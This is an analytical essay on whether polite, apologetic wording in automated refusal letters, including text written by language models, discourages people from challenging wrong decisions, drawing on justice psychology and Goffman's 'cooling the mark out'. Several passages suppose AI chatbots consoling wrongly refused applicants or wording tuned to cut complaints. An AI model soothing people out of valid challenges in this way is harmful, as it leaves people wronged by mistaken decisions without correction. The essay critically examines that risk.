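# Does warm, apologetic AI language stop people from challenging harmful automated decisions?

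## Automated refusals, polite wording and the steps to a challenge

Banks, insurers, public agencies and online platforms use automated systems to decide, or help their staff decide, who gets a loan, a benefit, a payout or an account. Some also use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write the messages announcing these decisions and to answer questions about them. Language models easily produce polite, sympathetic prose. Whether that prose makes people less likely to notice a mistake or appeal against it is a question for law and psychology as much as for computer science. The question concerns adverse decisions, which deny or take away something a person wanted, and challenges, which are any steps taken to get such a decision reviewed or changed, such as a query, complaint, objection, appeal or lawsuit.

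Take a woman who applies online for a $6,000 loan to replace her car. The lender accepts a payslip as proof of employment if it is less than 60 days old. Hers is three weeks old, but the lender's software misreads the date and rejects the application. Under the lender's own rule the decision is wrong. She might learn of it in any of these wordings:

- Bare: "Application 4417, personal loan, $6,000: declined."
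- Warm, without reasons: "Thank you so much for thinking of us. We know how much a reliable car matters, and we looked at your application with real care. We're so sorry that we can't offer you a loan right now, and we wish you the very best."
- Plain, with reasons and an appeal route: "We declined your application for a $6,000 loan. Our automated system made this decision because the payslip you uploaded was more than 60 days old. If you think this is a mistake, you can ask for a review within 60 days, using the form below. An employee who had no part in the decision will check it and will look at any new documents."

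The bare and warm messages give her the same single fact. Only the plain message includes something she can check against her payslip.

These messages separate four things that discussions of "polite refusals" tend to conflate: warmth, apology, explanation and notice of the right to appeal. Warmth is wording that conveys friendliness, sympathy or care, whatever information comes with it. An apology expresses regret. A partial apology expresses only sympathy, while a full one also accepts responsibility. The lender could hardly give a full apology here without admitting that it misread the payslip. An explanation gives the grounds for the decision. Notice of the right to appeal states whom to ask for a review, how, and by when.

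Official templates show that these features vary independently. In *Sample Form C-5* (2022), a model letter from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, the lender thanks the applicant, mentions a careful review and is "sorry to advise you" that it cannot grant the loan. The letter doesn't state the reasons for the refusal, but the applicant may request them within 60 days, and the lender then has 30 days to send them. If the lender used a credit score, the form has room for the factors that lowered it. The full set of templates, which CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* reproduces from the federal regulation, also includes a form with no greeting or regret, just a checklist of 23 possible reasons and a line for others. Another form combines thanks, regret and reasons. The checklist form tells the applicant more about the refusal than the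 apologetic Form C-5 does, yet a lender that uses either properly complies with the corresponding notice rule.

Even a notice with reasons may explain little. Under the same appendix, a lender must disclose the factors it actually used and may not just tick the nearest one on the list, but it need not describe how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The woman with the payslip would see the error at once if the reason given were "more than 60 days old", but "unable to verify employment" would leave her guessing.

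The model credit refusals contain a contact for questions, a right to dispute errors in a credit report and the name of the agency that enforces the law against discrimination, but none offers a second decision by somebody else at the lender. SSA's *ALS UTIs* (2022), a collection of standard paragraphs for letters from the US Social Security Administration, is a better model for explaining an appeal route in plain words. Claimants learn that they have 60 days to appeal, that a person who did not make the first decision will decide the case, which form to use, and that they can get help filling it out.

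A lender could add the warm message's thanks and sympathy to the top of the plain message and keep every fact. If applicants who received the plain message appealed more often than those who received the warm one, either the sympathy or the missing reasons and deadline could explain the difference. Isolating the effect of warmth requires comparing the plain message with the combined version.

### Four kinds of justice

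*Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) traces the history of the terms psychologists use for part of this. Until 1975, research on fairness mostly concerned distributive justice, the perceived fairness of the outcome. Adams had proposed in 1965 that people compare the ratio of what they put in to what they got out with someone else's. The loan applicant makes this comparison if she asks why a colleague with the same pay and credit record got the money.

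In 1975, Thibaut and Walker introduced procedural justice, the perceived fairness of the process behind a decision. They studied legal disputes decided by a third party, such as an arbitrator. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, which means having the chance and enough time to present one's arguments. They argued that people will let someone else decide as long as they can put their own case. Leventhal then extended the idea beyond the law. In his account, a fair procedure is consistent and unbiased, uses accurate information, has a mechanism for correcting flawed decisions, meets ethical standards and takes account of the views of the groups it affects. The review route in the plain message is one such mechanism, so it is part of procedural justice however curtly the lender announces it.

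In 1986 Bies and Moag used the term interactional justice for the way decision-makers treat people while carrying out a procedure. Greenberg later divided it into interpersonal justice, the perceived politeness and respect of the treatment, and informational justice, the perceived adequacy and honesty of the explanation. According to Colquitt and colleagues, he argued for the division on the grounds that sensitivity can make people feel better about a bad outcome, while an explanation gives them what they need to evaluate the procedure. The warm refusal message is full of sensitivity but contains no information that would help the recipient evaluate the procedure.

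Not everyone accepted these boundaries. Bies withdrew his claim that interactional justice was a separate type, and many researchers measured courteous treatment and sound procedure on one combined scale. Colquitt published separate measures for all four kinds of justice in 2001, and *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) treats all four as applying to decisions by AI too. Studying the effect of warmth requires separate measures, because researchers cannot tell from a combined score whether people responded to kind words or to a real chance of correction.

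All four terms describe perceptions, since research in this field counts an act as just if most people perceive it as just. A lender can therefore raise interpersonal justice by rewriting a letter without correcting the misread payslip.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

People can feel that a decision is unfair without appealing it. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981), an influential article in the sociology of law, describes three steps between an injury and a dispute: naming, blaming and claiming. In naming, a person recognises that an experience has harmed her. In blaming, she holds somebody else at fault and believes that something could be done about it. In claiming, she takes the grievance to the party she holds responsible and asks for a remedy. If that party refuses, there is a dispute. The article gives the example of shipyard workers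 who installed insulation and for years took it for granted that they would end up short of breath. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only once the workers saw their breathing as a problem, and a worker had a grievance once he held his employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible.

A challenge is an act of claiming, so an organization's complaint records don't include people who drop out earlier. Yet Felstiner and colleagues suggest that naming, though hard to study, may be the critical step, because the amount of disputing in a society may depend more on what people first perceive as an injury than on anything they decide later. They add that failures of perception may be "self-induced or externally manipulated". The applicant can hardly overlook the refusal, but she can overlook the misread date, which is the injury she would need to notice. A message that gives no reasons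 is enough to keep her from seeing the error, whether its wording is bare or warm. Warm wording could also reassure her. If she reads that the lender looked at her application "with real care", she may see less reason to ask what it checked.

Wording could also affect whom the applicant blames. Felstiner and colleagues distinguish a grievance from a complaint against no one in particular, such as one about the weather. Sympathy can make a refusal seem like no one's fault, a misfortune that the lender and the applicant both regret. A full apology should have the opposite effect because it identifies a responsible party. Felstiner and colleagues also say that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as injurious or to voice a grievance about it. Giving reasons can encourage self-blame. CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022), the model letter for refusals by a credit scoring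 system, lists reasons why the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants". The explanation is polite, but its grammar places the shortfall in her rather than in the system, so an informative letter can help with naming but hinder blaming.

At the claiming stage, practical details such as an address, a form and a date matter most. Warmth might still have an effect. A kind letter can discourage a complaint by making it feel rude, or encourage one by suggesting that the lender would listen. Reasoning alone cannot settle which effect is stronger. Plain wording can also deter people. Some of the SSA's standard paragraphs warn that a review may extend to parts of the decision the claimant agrees with and make them less favorable. This warning is honest and useful, but it may well put some people off.

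### Two roles of an AI system

So far the wording has come from the organization that refused, but an AI system can also write it without having made the decision. *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI* (Kell, 2025) reports that claims investigators at the US insurer used a generative tool that helped remove jargon from the company's 50,000 daily customer messages and make them more empathetic. Humans still made the decisions, although the company's chief information officer expected to become comfortable in time with "letting AI actually have the conversation". In the older, reverse arrangement, a scoring system decides and the lender sends a letter from a template that people wrote. Since the decision and its wording can come from different sources, findings about how people react to algorithmic decisions do not necessarily apply to AI-written prose.

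AI systems can also advise the person affected by a decision. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that ChatGPT receives 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including messages about comparing plans, understanding prices and handling claims. It describes a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease whose insurer had denied a therapy that his clinician recommended. He used ChatGPT to find trials and case reports and compile a literature review with citations, which supported his appeal, and he won approval through arbitration. OpenAI chose this case to promote its product, so it doesn't show how often such help succeeds. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) says that insurers use AI to deny care and that patients can use it to challenge denials.

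Sympathy from the lender might reduce the anger that would have led the applicant to request a review, whereas the same sympathy from an adviser might give her the confidence to request one. Felstiner and colleagues observe that lawyers give emotional and social support to clients who are unsure of themselves, but also that they sometimes "cool out" clients with legitimate grievances, persuading them that the matter is not serious or not worth pursuing. An assistant could do the same by consoling the applicant when it should have suggested that she check the date on her payslip. An adviser that supports her case whatever the documents show may instead lead her to file an appeal she has no grounds to win.

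The roles can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A refused applicant who asks the lender's chatbot what happened may feel that she is getting advice, though the chatbot belongs to the party she might have to challenge. The same company's models can also serve both sides of a dispute. Travelers, another US insurer, has an assistant built on OpenAI models that answers policy questions and takes customers through the first report of car damage. A customer unhappy with the eventual result can turn to OpenAI's ChatGPT for help.

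### What counts as suppression

Suppression is a fall in valid challenges caused by the wording of a decision when the decision itself stays the same. A challenge is valid if the decision was wrong under the rules that applied, as the loan refusal was. The definition covers all aspects of wording, including missing reasons, so proving suppression would not prove that warmth caused it.

A fall in complaints would not prove suppression either. If complaints drop by a fifth after the lender adopts a warmer letter, there may be other explanations. The lender may have repaired its date reader in the same month, leaving fewer wrong refusals to complain about, or it may have refused fewer people. The applicants who stopped complaining may have been ones it had correctly refused, so the number of valid challenges lost has to be calculated separately. Or the lender may have begun to log phone calls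 as "inquiries" instead of complaints; Felstiner and colleagues warn that litigation rates, like crime rates, can be "produced" and manipulated. A steady total would not rule out suppression, because a rise in hopeless challenges can hide a fall in valid ones.

To detect suppression, a researcher has to know which refusals were wrong, including the ones nobody challenged. Felstiner and colleagues describe the same difficulty with their shipyard workers. To learn why some sick workers do not know they are sick, a researcher must first distinguish them from the healthy, and questions about symptoms are likely to change what the workers notice. Asking refused applicants whether the lender made a mistake would likewise lead some of them to look for one. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by working from documents. The article mentions unfair loan contracts, which a researcher can identify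 by reading them, without questioning the buyers. Automated refusals often leave such a file. An auditor can reapply the lender's rule to the payslip, record whether the refusal was wrong, and only then look up whether the applicant challenged it and which letter she received.

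## The view that courtesy quiets people who have been wronged

Goffman's (1952) essay *On Cooling the Mark Out* is a classic source for the idea that kindness can head off a complaint. It describes a confidence game in which the operators let their victim, the "mark", win some money, persuade him to stake more, and then arrange an "accident" in which he loses it all. They expect him to go home and say nothing, but some marks want to call the police, so one operator may stay behind to control the mark's anger. This "cooler" consoles him and offers a way of looking at the loss that makes it easier to accept.

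The mark joined the scheme believing that he was shrewd. Now he has lost money and has to see himself as easily fooled. The cooler's job is to repair his self-image. Goffman thinks honest institutions need coolers too, because reasonable expectations can also fail, and because a department store can't leave town the way a gang of swindlers can. His examples include complaint departments and restaurant hostesses. The woman whose lender misread the date on her payslip fits this wider account, because nobody set out to cheat her, but she had thought of herself as someone a bank would lend to.

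Several of the techniques Goffman lists have counterparts in customer service. One is for a manager to hear a customer out patiently, knowing that "the full expression of a complaint is likely to weaken it". Another is to stall, so that the anger has no target and the mark gets used to the loss before he is sure of it. A third is to offer a consolation prize, as when a medical school steers a failing student towards dentistry. A lender could similarly offer a smaller loan or invite the applicant to reapply in six months.

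A mark who refuses consolation may "squawk", Goffman's word for making a formal complaint to an authority that has to take notice. In his account, the operator consoles the mark partly to prevent this. He adds that coolers in service organizations protect themselves from guilt by telling themselves that complaints are "a sign of bile, not a sign of injury". Goffman gives many examples but no counts, so he describes how consolation could silence people but not how often it does. His central case also differs from the loan refusal. The mark usually knows that he has lost his money to somebody, but the applicant doesn't know that the lender made a mistake. Consolation might therefore keep her from looking for the error at all, whereas it can only keep the mark from making a claim.

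### Fair treatment as a double-edged sword

MacCoun (2005) brought Goffman's argument into procedural justice research in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of three decades of studies. MacCoun accepts that people care about how authorities treat them. In the 1980s, New Jersey tried to relieve its courts by sending car accident claims worth up to $15,000 to arbitration, with simple, informal hearings. Instead, more cases ended in a hearing, and private settlements fell from 92% to 45%. Litigants most often wanted a hearing so they could tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning.

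Psychologists disagree about why people want a fair process. On the instrumental view, they want it because it should get them a better result. Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) contrast this with the relational view, on which people also judge their standing in a group by how its authorities treat them. Politeness then matters because it signals that the authority regards a person as a full member. MacCoun reports that in this work, before people knew an outcome, they preferred whichever procedure seemed likely to favor them, but once they knew it, they judged the procedure by how well they had been treated. A refusal letter tells people the outcome, so it reaches them when treatment matters most. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 studies in *An integrative framework* and found that the perceived fairness of a process typically matters more when the outcome is bad.

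MacCoun calls this a double-edged sword. The wish for dignity and a hearing helps people cooperate when resources are scarce, but it also gives authorities an "inexpensive way to coopt citizens". He describes a settlement conference that produced terms the lawyers liked, though the plaintiff's lawyer worried that his client would reject them unless she had a hearing. The judge put on his robe, invited her into an otherwise empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement. MacCoun also reports that an insurance executive asked him and a colleague how to make meetings between clients and adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims. These are anecdotes, but the executive's request shows that at least one company saw perceived fairness as a way to reduce challenges.

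Fox (1999), in *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice*, goes further and blames the researchers. *Negative Illusions*, Jost's 1995 review of the psychological evidence, defines false consciousness, a term from Marxist theory, as holding false beliefs that run against one's own interests and help keep one at a disadvantage. Fox argues that a focus on procedure encourages such beliefs in three ways. Procedures that look fair often aren't. Even a technically fair procedure may have a predetermined outcome. And researchers who find that people care more about procedure than outcomes can end up saying that they should, and that authorities should draw attention away from the result and towards the method.

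Others made related criticisms of law and politics. Haney (1991), in *Fourteenth Amendment and Symbolic Legality*, counts the constitutional promise of due process among the central symbols of American law. According to MacCoun's summary, Haney thinks preoccupation with due process keeps Americans from confronting large inequalities. Fox quotes Haney's remark that due process is "used most by those who need it least". Even Tyler, the psychologist most closely associated with the relational view, wrote with McGraw in 1986 that socialization leads citizens to focus on their chances to speak instead of their actual control over decisions.

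Haney and Fox write mostly about hearings, courts and rules, which are much more substantial than a friendly paragraph. Their criticism extends to wording only if politeness alone can make a process seem fair. MacCoun cites some support for that premise. In a study of people involved in injury lawsuits in three counties, satisfaction with the outcome was more strongly correlated with feeling treated with dignity than with the length or cost of the case. This doesn't establish that dignified treatment caused the satisfaction, because satisfied litigants may remember their treatment as more dignified than it was.

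Critics often object that talk of false consciousness is patronizing, since the scholar claims to know other people's interests better than they do. MacCoun thinks researchers can avoid this by comparing what people believe about a procedure with what the procedure does. If the loan applicant believes that the lender checked her documents properly, an auditor can easily open the file and find that it didn't, without any theory of her real interests.

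### A say after the decision

The best-known experimental support for the critics is a 1990 study by Lind, Kanfer and Earley. As MacCoun describes it, students did a simulated job in which the experimenter set their workload, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In the first, the students had no chance to comment. In the second, the experimenter described a demanding schedule as tentative, asked for their views, and then chose one closer to what they wanted. In the third, he announced the demanding schedule as final but said he would welcome comments. He listened, then repeated the decision in "a calm and reassuring tone".

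Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as significantly fairer than students who had no say did, and felt more in control. Lind and colleagues warned that people might consider a procedure fair even when it was "patently unfair" by objective criteria. They expected the effect to be stronger when a decision-maker hides that comments make no difference, which they suspected was more common in real life than openly saying so.

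The experiment resembles the situation of a refused applicant who vents to a sympathetic chatbot that can't reopen her case. But Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) point out in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* that people who speak after a decision often think their comments might still have some effect. If the students didn't quite believe that the schedule was final, their ratings partly reflected a hope of changing it.

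Hildreth and colleagues tested whether having a say makes people more hopeful about the outcome. They had 129 students list uses for a cardboard box and told them that the more creative half would each win $5. Some students then explained why their ideas deserved to win, while others wrote about their hometown. The students who argued their case were more confident of winning, by about half a point on a standardized scale (0.21 against −0.30), even though giving everyone a say could not raise the number of winners. Across two experiments, such hopes explained only part of why people thought a process was fairer when it gave them a say, so the results support a weaker version of the critics' point.

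The thesis *Action or opportunity* reports a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates in which having the opportunity to speak predicted perceived fairness, but actually speaking didn't. By analogy, a line such as "we'd love to hear your thoughts" could make a refusal seem fairer to applicants who never reply. None of these experiments counted challenges to decisions. In the 1990 study, the calm tone always came with the chance to comment, so its separate effect is unknown.

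### How courtesy could stop a challenge

Critics of courteous refusals can draw on four mechanisms, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**Courtesy as evidence of a fair process.** The applicant can't watch the lender's software read her payslip, so she has to judge the process by what she can see. Lind and van den Bos's fairness heuristic theory describes this kind of substitution. According to MacCoun's summary, people want to know whether they can trust an authority with power over them, and they use whatever information about fairness they have to fill in what they lack. Tyler and Huo make the related point that people who believe someone is acting out of goodwill feel less need to predict what that person will do. If the warm refusal persuades the applicant of the lender's goodwill, she may not think to check the decision.

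This effect has limits. Fox cites research by Daly and Tripp showing that people in organizations who can't observe a procedure tend to judge it by its outcome, so they would treat a refusal as evidence of unfairness. MacCoun describes an experiment by Skitka and Houston in which people who had independent evidence of a defendant's innocence considered his conviction unfair even when the trial was proper. An applicant who can see that her payslip is three weeks old has that kind of evidence. Courtesy should therefore have most influence when the letter leaves out the detail that would expose the mistake.

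Goffman's cooler tries to reduce anger, and attribution research explains how courtesy might do so. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2002), in *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations*, summarise earlier findings that people resent a bad outcome more when they hold the other party responsible for it, and that they are less inclined to hold that party responsible if it followed fair procedures. A wronged customer who feels less resentment has less reason to spend an evening on an appeal form. Studies of fired workers and of patients who sued their doctors bear on whether this happens outside the laboratory. But anger isn't the only motive for a challenge, since the applicant still needs a car.

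**Self-blame.** An applicant who is refused by a fair process may conclude that the fault is hers. Felstiner and colleagues suggested that people who blame themselves are less likely to voice a grievance. Brockner and colleagues examined the link between fair procedures and self-blame in four studies. In one, 111 students took a test of managerial potential and received good or bad results. The researchers tried to make the procedure seem fair or unfair, but this failed, so they used the students' own ratings of its fairness. Students who rated it as fairer were more likely to attribute their result to their own effort and ability (r = 0.52). A survey of 229 dental hygienists found that when they thought their employer decided things fairly, their commitment to the practice depended less on how well it rewarded them, and their opinion of their own work depended more on those rewards.

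In a further experiment, Brockner and colleagues tested accuracy and respect separately, which is necessary to isolate the effect of warm wording. They asked 240 students to imagine applying for a job. Some read that the selection committee had used good or bad interviewing methods and so had formed an accurate or inaccurate impression of them. Others read that the committee's letter was respectful and sincere, or the opposite. The students then rated how they felt about their abilities on a five-point scale.

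| What the rejected applicants read | Average self-rating |
|---|---|
| Accurate procedure | 3.28 |
| Inaccurate procedure | 3.51 |
| Respectful letter | 3.40 |
| Disrespectful letter | 3.34 |

Self-ratings were lower when the rejection came from an accurate procedure than when it came from an inaccurate one. A respectful letter didn't lower them; if anything, the average was slightly higher. Brockner and colleagues acknowledge that readers might infer an accurate procedure from a respectful letter, but any such inference was too weak to lower self-ratings in the same way. This counts against the simplest version of the self-blame argument. In the warm refusal, "we're so sorry" probably wouldn't make the applicant doubt herself. The assurance that the lender looked at her application "with real care" might, because it is a claim about accuracy, and in her case the claim is misleading. The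 study is limited because it told students what to believe about an imaginary committee and measured self-esteem, not willingness to appeal.

In *Towards a "Fairer" Conception of Process Fairness*, Brockner, Wiesenfeld and Diekmann (2009) argued that people don't always want fairer treatment, because very fair treatment can interfere with their need to feel good about themselves. If they are right, a rejected applicant might prefer a rude letter because it lets her think badly of the lender instead of herself.

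Complaining about someone who has been kind can feel rude or embarrassing. Goffman notes that etiquette requires people to accept a friendly approach graciously or decline it tactfully, and that swindlers befriend their victims partly to have an excuse to stay with them while they calm down. He also sees a general norm of keeping up one's spirits and making the best of a loss. Fox lists the belief that protest is embarrassing among the forms of false consciousness in Jost's review. These sources make it plausible that embarrassment discourages complaints, but none of them tests whether a friendly refusal leaves people too embarrassed to appeal or makes them more willing to.

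### What AI might add

The research described so far did not involve AI systems. The reasons for expecting AI to make these effects stronger are arguments, not findings.

Most importantly, when an employee writes a considerate letter about a particular applicant's car and commute, the effort suggests that somebody read the file. A language model can produce the same letter in seconds from a few database fields, even if nobody checked anything. An applicant who still takes such a letter as a sign of attention will overestimate how carefully the lender handled her case. This effect could fade as people learn how little effort these letters now take.

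Chatbots also remove a limit on how many angry people can be calmed. Goffman's hostesses and floorwalkers can listen to only so many people, and he thinks human coolers find this "dirty work" distasteful because they can't help feeling some guilt about the person suffering in front of them. A complaints clerk who hears the same story from ten applicants in a morning may start to suspect the date reader and tell a manager. A chatbot can hear the same story from ten thousand applicants, at any hour, and nobody at the lender may find out unless its designers have built in a way to report patterns.

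Self-blame might grow because the messages are private and all have the same tone. If the software misreads 3,000 payslips, each applicant receives a considerate note about her own circumstances and can't see that 2,999 others have the same problem. A reliably pleasant model removes an accidental safeguard. Under a human system, a few applicants would have met a brusque or careless employee, got angry and appealed, and their appeals might have exposed the fault for everybody.

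The argument is less clear for embarrassment. A company can give its assistant a first name and a friendly manner, but people may feel freer to complain to software because it has no feelings to hurt.

Finally, a company can tune its wording to reduce complaints. Suppose a lender sends each of two versions of its refusal to 50,000 applicants, adopts whichever brings fewer complaints, and repeats the test every month with new versions written by a language model. Complaint counts include valid challenges as well as hopeless ones, so the process will favor any wording that puts people off complaining, including wording that hides mistakes. The insurance executive who consulted MacCoun had to ask an expert how to reduce contested claims, but this lender could find out by trial and error.

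### Sincere and manipulative courtesy

Tyler answers such worries partly by pointing to the scope of his research. MacCoun quotes him as writing in 1990 that such research is "neutral" on how good the legal system is, and in 2003 that his model doesn't address whether people ought to defer to legal authorities. This defends the researchers, who can find that respectful treatment makes people more accepting of decisions without believing that people should accept them. But a company can use the finding for any purpose, so Tyler's answer doesn't protect the applicant.

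The relational model also suggests a more substantial reply, that courtesy works only if people think it is sincere, because they respond to what they believe an authority's motives are. In a California survey by Tyler and Huo, cited by MacCoun, people's willingness to accept police and court decisions was more closely related to how trustworthy they found the authorities (a coefficient of 0.46) and how fairly they felt treated (0.32) than to the fairness of the outcome (0.09). People do sometimes recognize insincerity. Fox cites Cohen's argument that employees may dismiss a company's consultation exercises as obviously biased, though he thinks this happens less in legal settings, where the decision-makers appear neutral. But the survey measured whether authorities *seemed* trustworthy, and a skilled manipulator will seem so too.

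The judge who put on his robe may have sincerely believed that the plaintiff deserved a hearing, or he may only have wanted her signature. She would have seen the same robe and witness chair either way, so his motives alone can't settle the matter. It mattered more to her interests whether anything she said could have changed the settlement. A lender can likewise be sincerely sorry and still leave the misread payslip uncorrected.

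MacCoun therefore wants researchers to study authorities as well as citizens: how they choose procedures, how they describe them to the public, and whether they adopt empty ones out of self-interest. Motives will be hard to find in a company that chooses its wording by counting complaints. Cohen, whose definition Fox quotes, reserves the term "fabrications of justice" for false beliefs that beneficiaries of an injustice intentionally produce in its victims. The lender's managers could honestly deny doing this, because they never meant to mislead anyone and only kept the letter that performed best. An outsider would learn more from the results of the letter tests, if someone had also checked how many of the silent applicants had been wrongly refused.

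## The view that courtesy is owed, and that other things keep people from appealing

If the lender responded to these criticisms by cutting every refusal to one line, nobody could accuse it of soothing people into silence, but the woman with the three-week-old payslip would be no closer to a review. Some defenders of courtesy argue that the lender owes her a respectful explanation, even if it changes how many people complain. Others care little about manners and think people don't appeal because they don't know how, can't spare the effort or expect to lose. One person can hold both views, but the two need different evidence.

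### Explanation as a form of respect

The argument from dignity starts from the idea that a refused applicant can understand reasons and answer them. On this view, a lender that gives her no reasons treats her as an item to sort, which is wrong even if the refusal is correct and she does not want to appeal. A warm message without reasons is also wrong, because the lender consoles her when it should have answered her. Defenders and critics of warm language can therefore agree about that message. They disagree about a letter that is warm and gives full reasons, which critics suspect discourages people from appealing and defenders regard as simply decent.

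Psychologists make a similar demand when they measure fairness. Colquitt et al. (2015) list truthfulness and justification among the rules of fairness, alongside respect. *Dignity Is Distinct From Respect* (2025) adds that treating people with dignity involves considering their self-conscious emotions, such as humiliation. A lender could fail to do this by politely and accurately listing the ways an applicant compares badly with others.

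Members of the public also connect respect with usefulness. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes five three-hour workshops held in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US. The groups discussed imaginary systems for credit scoring, job screening, stroke diagnosis and policing, and had to choose between more accurate systems and ones that offered more explanation, appeal or oversight. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American participant said, and another called an explanation the foundation of an appeal. Others wanted explanations as advice, such as how to raise a credit score, and some saw them as a sign of respect or good will.

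Not everyone wanted an explanation. An American participant doubted they would understand a technical one, and preferred the most accurate system as long as they could discuss the result with someone. Several people saw no need for reasons when the facts were plain, as when a camera catches a driver running a red light. Another American noted that an explanation might show there was nothing to appeal. If the explanation is true, it spares the person a pointless appeal without preventing a valid one. These participants were discussing hypothetical decisions, which most of them didn't see as common in their daily lives, so their remarks show what they thought they would need, not what they would do after a refusal.

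A court case supports the link between explanation and appeal. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, describe how the Houston school district used a statistical system to evaluate teachers and end some of their contracts. The company behind the system kept its code and method secret. Twelve teachers and their union persuaded a court that this violated their right to due process, because they lacked the information to "meaningfully challenge" the dismissals. A kinder dismissal letter wouldn't have helped any of them check a score. The teachers did manage to sue without an explanation, by arguing that they were owed one. But a single borrower with a $6,000 loan at stake is unlikely to sue.

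The best-known evidence on respect and lawsuits supports the defenders less clearly than they might like. *The "Litigation Mentality" in Organizations* (Bies and Tyler, 1993) surveyed 141 employees about whether they would consider suing their employers. The most important factor in their answers was how fair they thought the organization's rules and procedures were, and they cared especially about how managers applied the rules and treated people. Bies and Tyler concluded that companies can't prevent lawsuits just by adding formal procedures, which may even backfire if the managers who run them behave badly.

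A defender would say this shows that disrespect is itself an injury and that people react to it. A critic would see the same result as an example of MacCoun's double-edged sword, since polite managers might face fewer lawsuits whatever they had done. A survey of what workers perceived and considered can't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't show which of them had a valid claim.

People also differ in how much weight they give to treatment. *Cultural Values and Authority Relations* reports that people who were less accepting of a large power gap between authorities and subordinates cared more about how authorities treated them, while those who accepted such a gap focused more on whether the outcome favored them. This matters for predicting how many people a courteous letter will placate or encourage. It doesn't affect the moral argument, because a lender can owe an explanation to someone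 who would not have asked for one.

### Whether a cold refusal deters people

Defenders can also argue, against the critics, that if people give up because an organization makes them feel worthless, courtesy might increase the number of valid challenges.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, recorded the kind of reaction this argument relies on. They asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about imaginary automated decisions on loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. The participant quoted in the title took a decision based on statistics to mean "tough luck". Another called the system "rude", and a third remarked sarcastically that an automatic rejection for promotion makes you feel like a valued employee. In workshops held by Woodruff and colleagues, a German participant compared an unexplained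 loan rejection to a hamster's wheel from which nobody can escape. People who feel this way might well decide that asking for a review would only humiliate them again.

But the "percentage" remark was an objection to judging a man by other people's records, and the hamster's wheel stood for a refusal without reasons. Neither complaint was mainly about curt wording, and an apologetic opening sentence would not address either. Participants in the British study responded better to explanations they could use. One approved of a loan refusal because it came with the information that £2,000 more income, or a smaller loan, would have changed the result. Another dismissed the fact that the bank had frozen 1.5% of women's accounts as "no information you can do anything with".

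Telling people what would change a result gives them recourse, but not necessarily grounds for a challenge. The man who learns that he needs £2,000 more income finds out how to satisfy the rule, but not whether the lender applied it correctly. The instruction "Upload a payslip less than 60 days old" would give the woman with the payslip both recourse and grounds for a challenge, because she has already done this and would see the mistake.

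Binns and colleagues followed up with two online studies. In the first, 325 people saw decisions with either a single style of explanation or none, and the style made little difference to how fair they found the decisions. In the second, 65 people could compare several styles, and the style mattered more. People who said they understood how a decision was made were also more inclined to think the outcome deserved (a correlation of 0.36). This fits poorly with the assumption that explanations mainly help people object, although a correlation can't show that understanding caused the acceptance. The researchers left out standard questions about interpersonal treatment because people in early tests found them hard to apply to a computer. They also gave participants no opportunity to appeal, so the studies don't test whether feeling despised makes people give up.

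Contempt can also provoke people to object. One American in the workshops imagined having to accept a machine's verdict because it was 95% accurate, and responded with an obscenity and "I don't agree with it." Similarly, in Bies and Tyler's survey, the workers who felt unfairly treated were the ones who thought about suing.

The two reactions may lead to different kinds of challenge. An employee who trusts her manager can complain to him, while one who feels despised may go to a lawyer or do nothing. Cold wording could then reduce requests for review while increasing lawsuits, and a researcher who counted only one of them would misjudge its effect. With a small loan, a lawsuit would cost more than it could win, so someone who doesn't request a review will probably do nothing.

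Coldness might also discourage people by making a system seem inflexible. Woodruff and colleagues found that participants valued negotiability, the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the formal criteria, for example because of a sudden medical bill. Participants thought people would sometimes agree to this but machines wouldn't. One said that calling a credit card company at 11:00 and again at 1:00 could get two different answers. Requests like these aren't valid challenges in the sense used here, because the original decision followed the rules. But someone who assumes that a machine never makes exceptions may also assume that it never corrects its mistakes.

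### Knowledge and the chance of winning

The second group of defenders starts by observing that people are often unhappy with decisions. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, by Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. If grievances are this common, the number of appeals may depend on what happens afterwards.

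A person who knows how to appeal will do so if *p* × *B* > *c*, where *p* is her estimate of the chance of winning, *B* is what winning is worth to her, and *c* is the value she puts on the time and trouble of appealing. Suppose borrowing elsewhere would cost the loan applicant $400 more, and she values the evening a review would take at $60. She should ask for a review if she thinks her chance of winning is better than 15%. If the lender tells her only that it was "unable to verify employment", she might put her chance at 10% and not appeal. If the lender also mentions the 60-day limit in its letter, she can look at her payslip and put her chance at 90%.

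Tyler, Huo and Lind (1999) argue in *The Two Psychologies of Conflict Resolution* that self-interest guides people when they choose a procedure they haven't yet been through. The applicant hasn't yet been through an appeal, so she might judge the lender's refusal by how polite it was and still decide whether to appeal based on her chances of winning.

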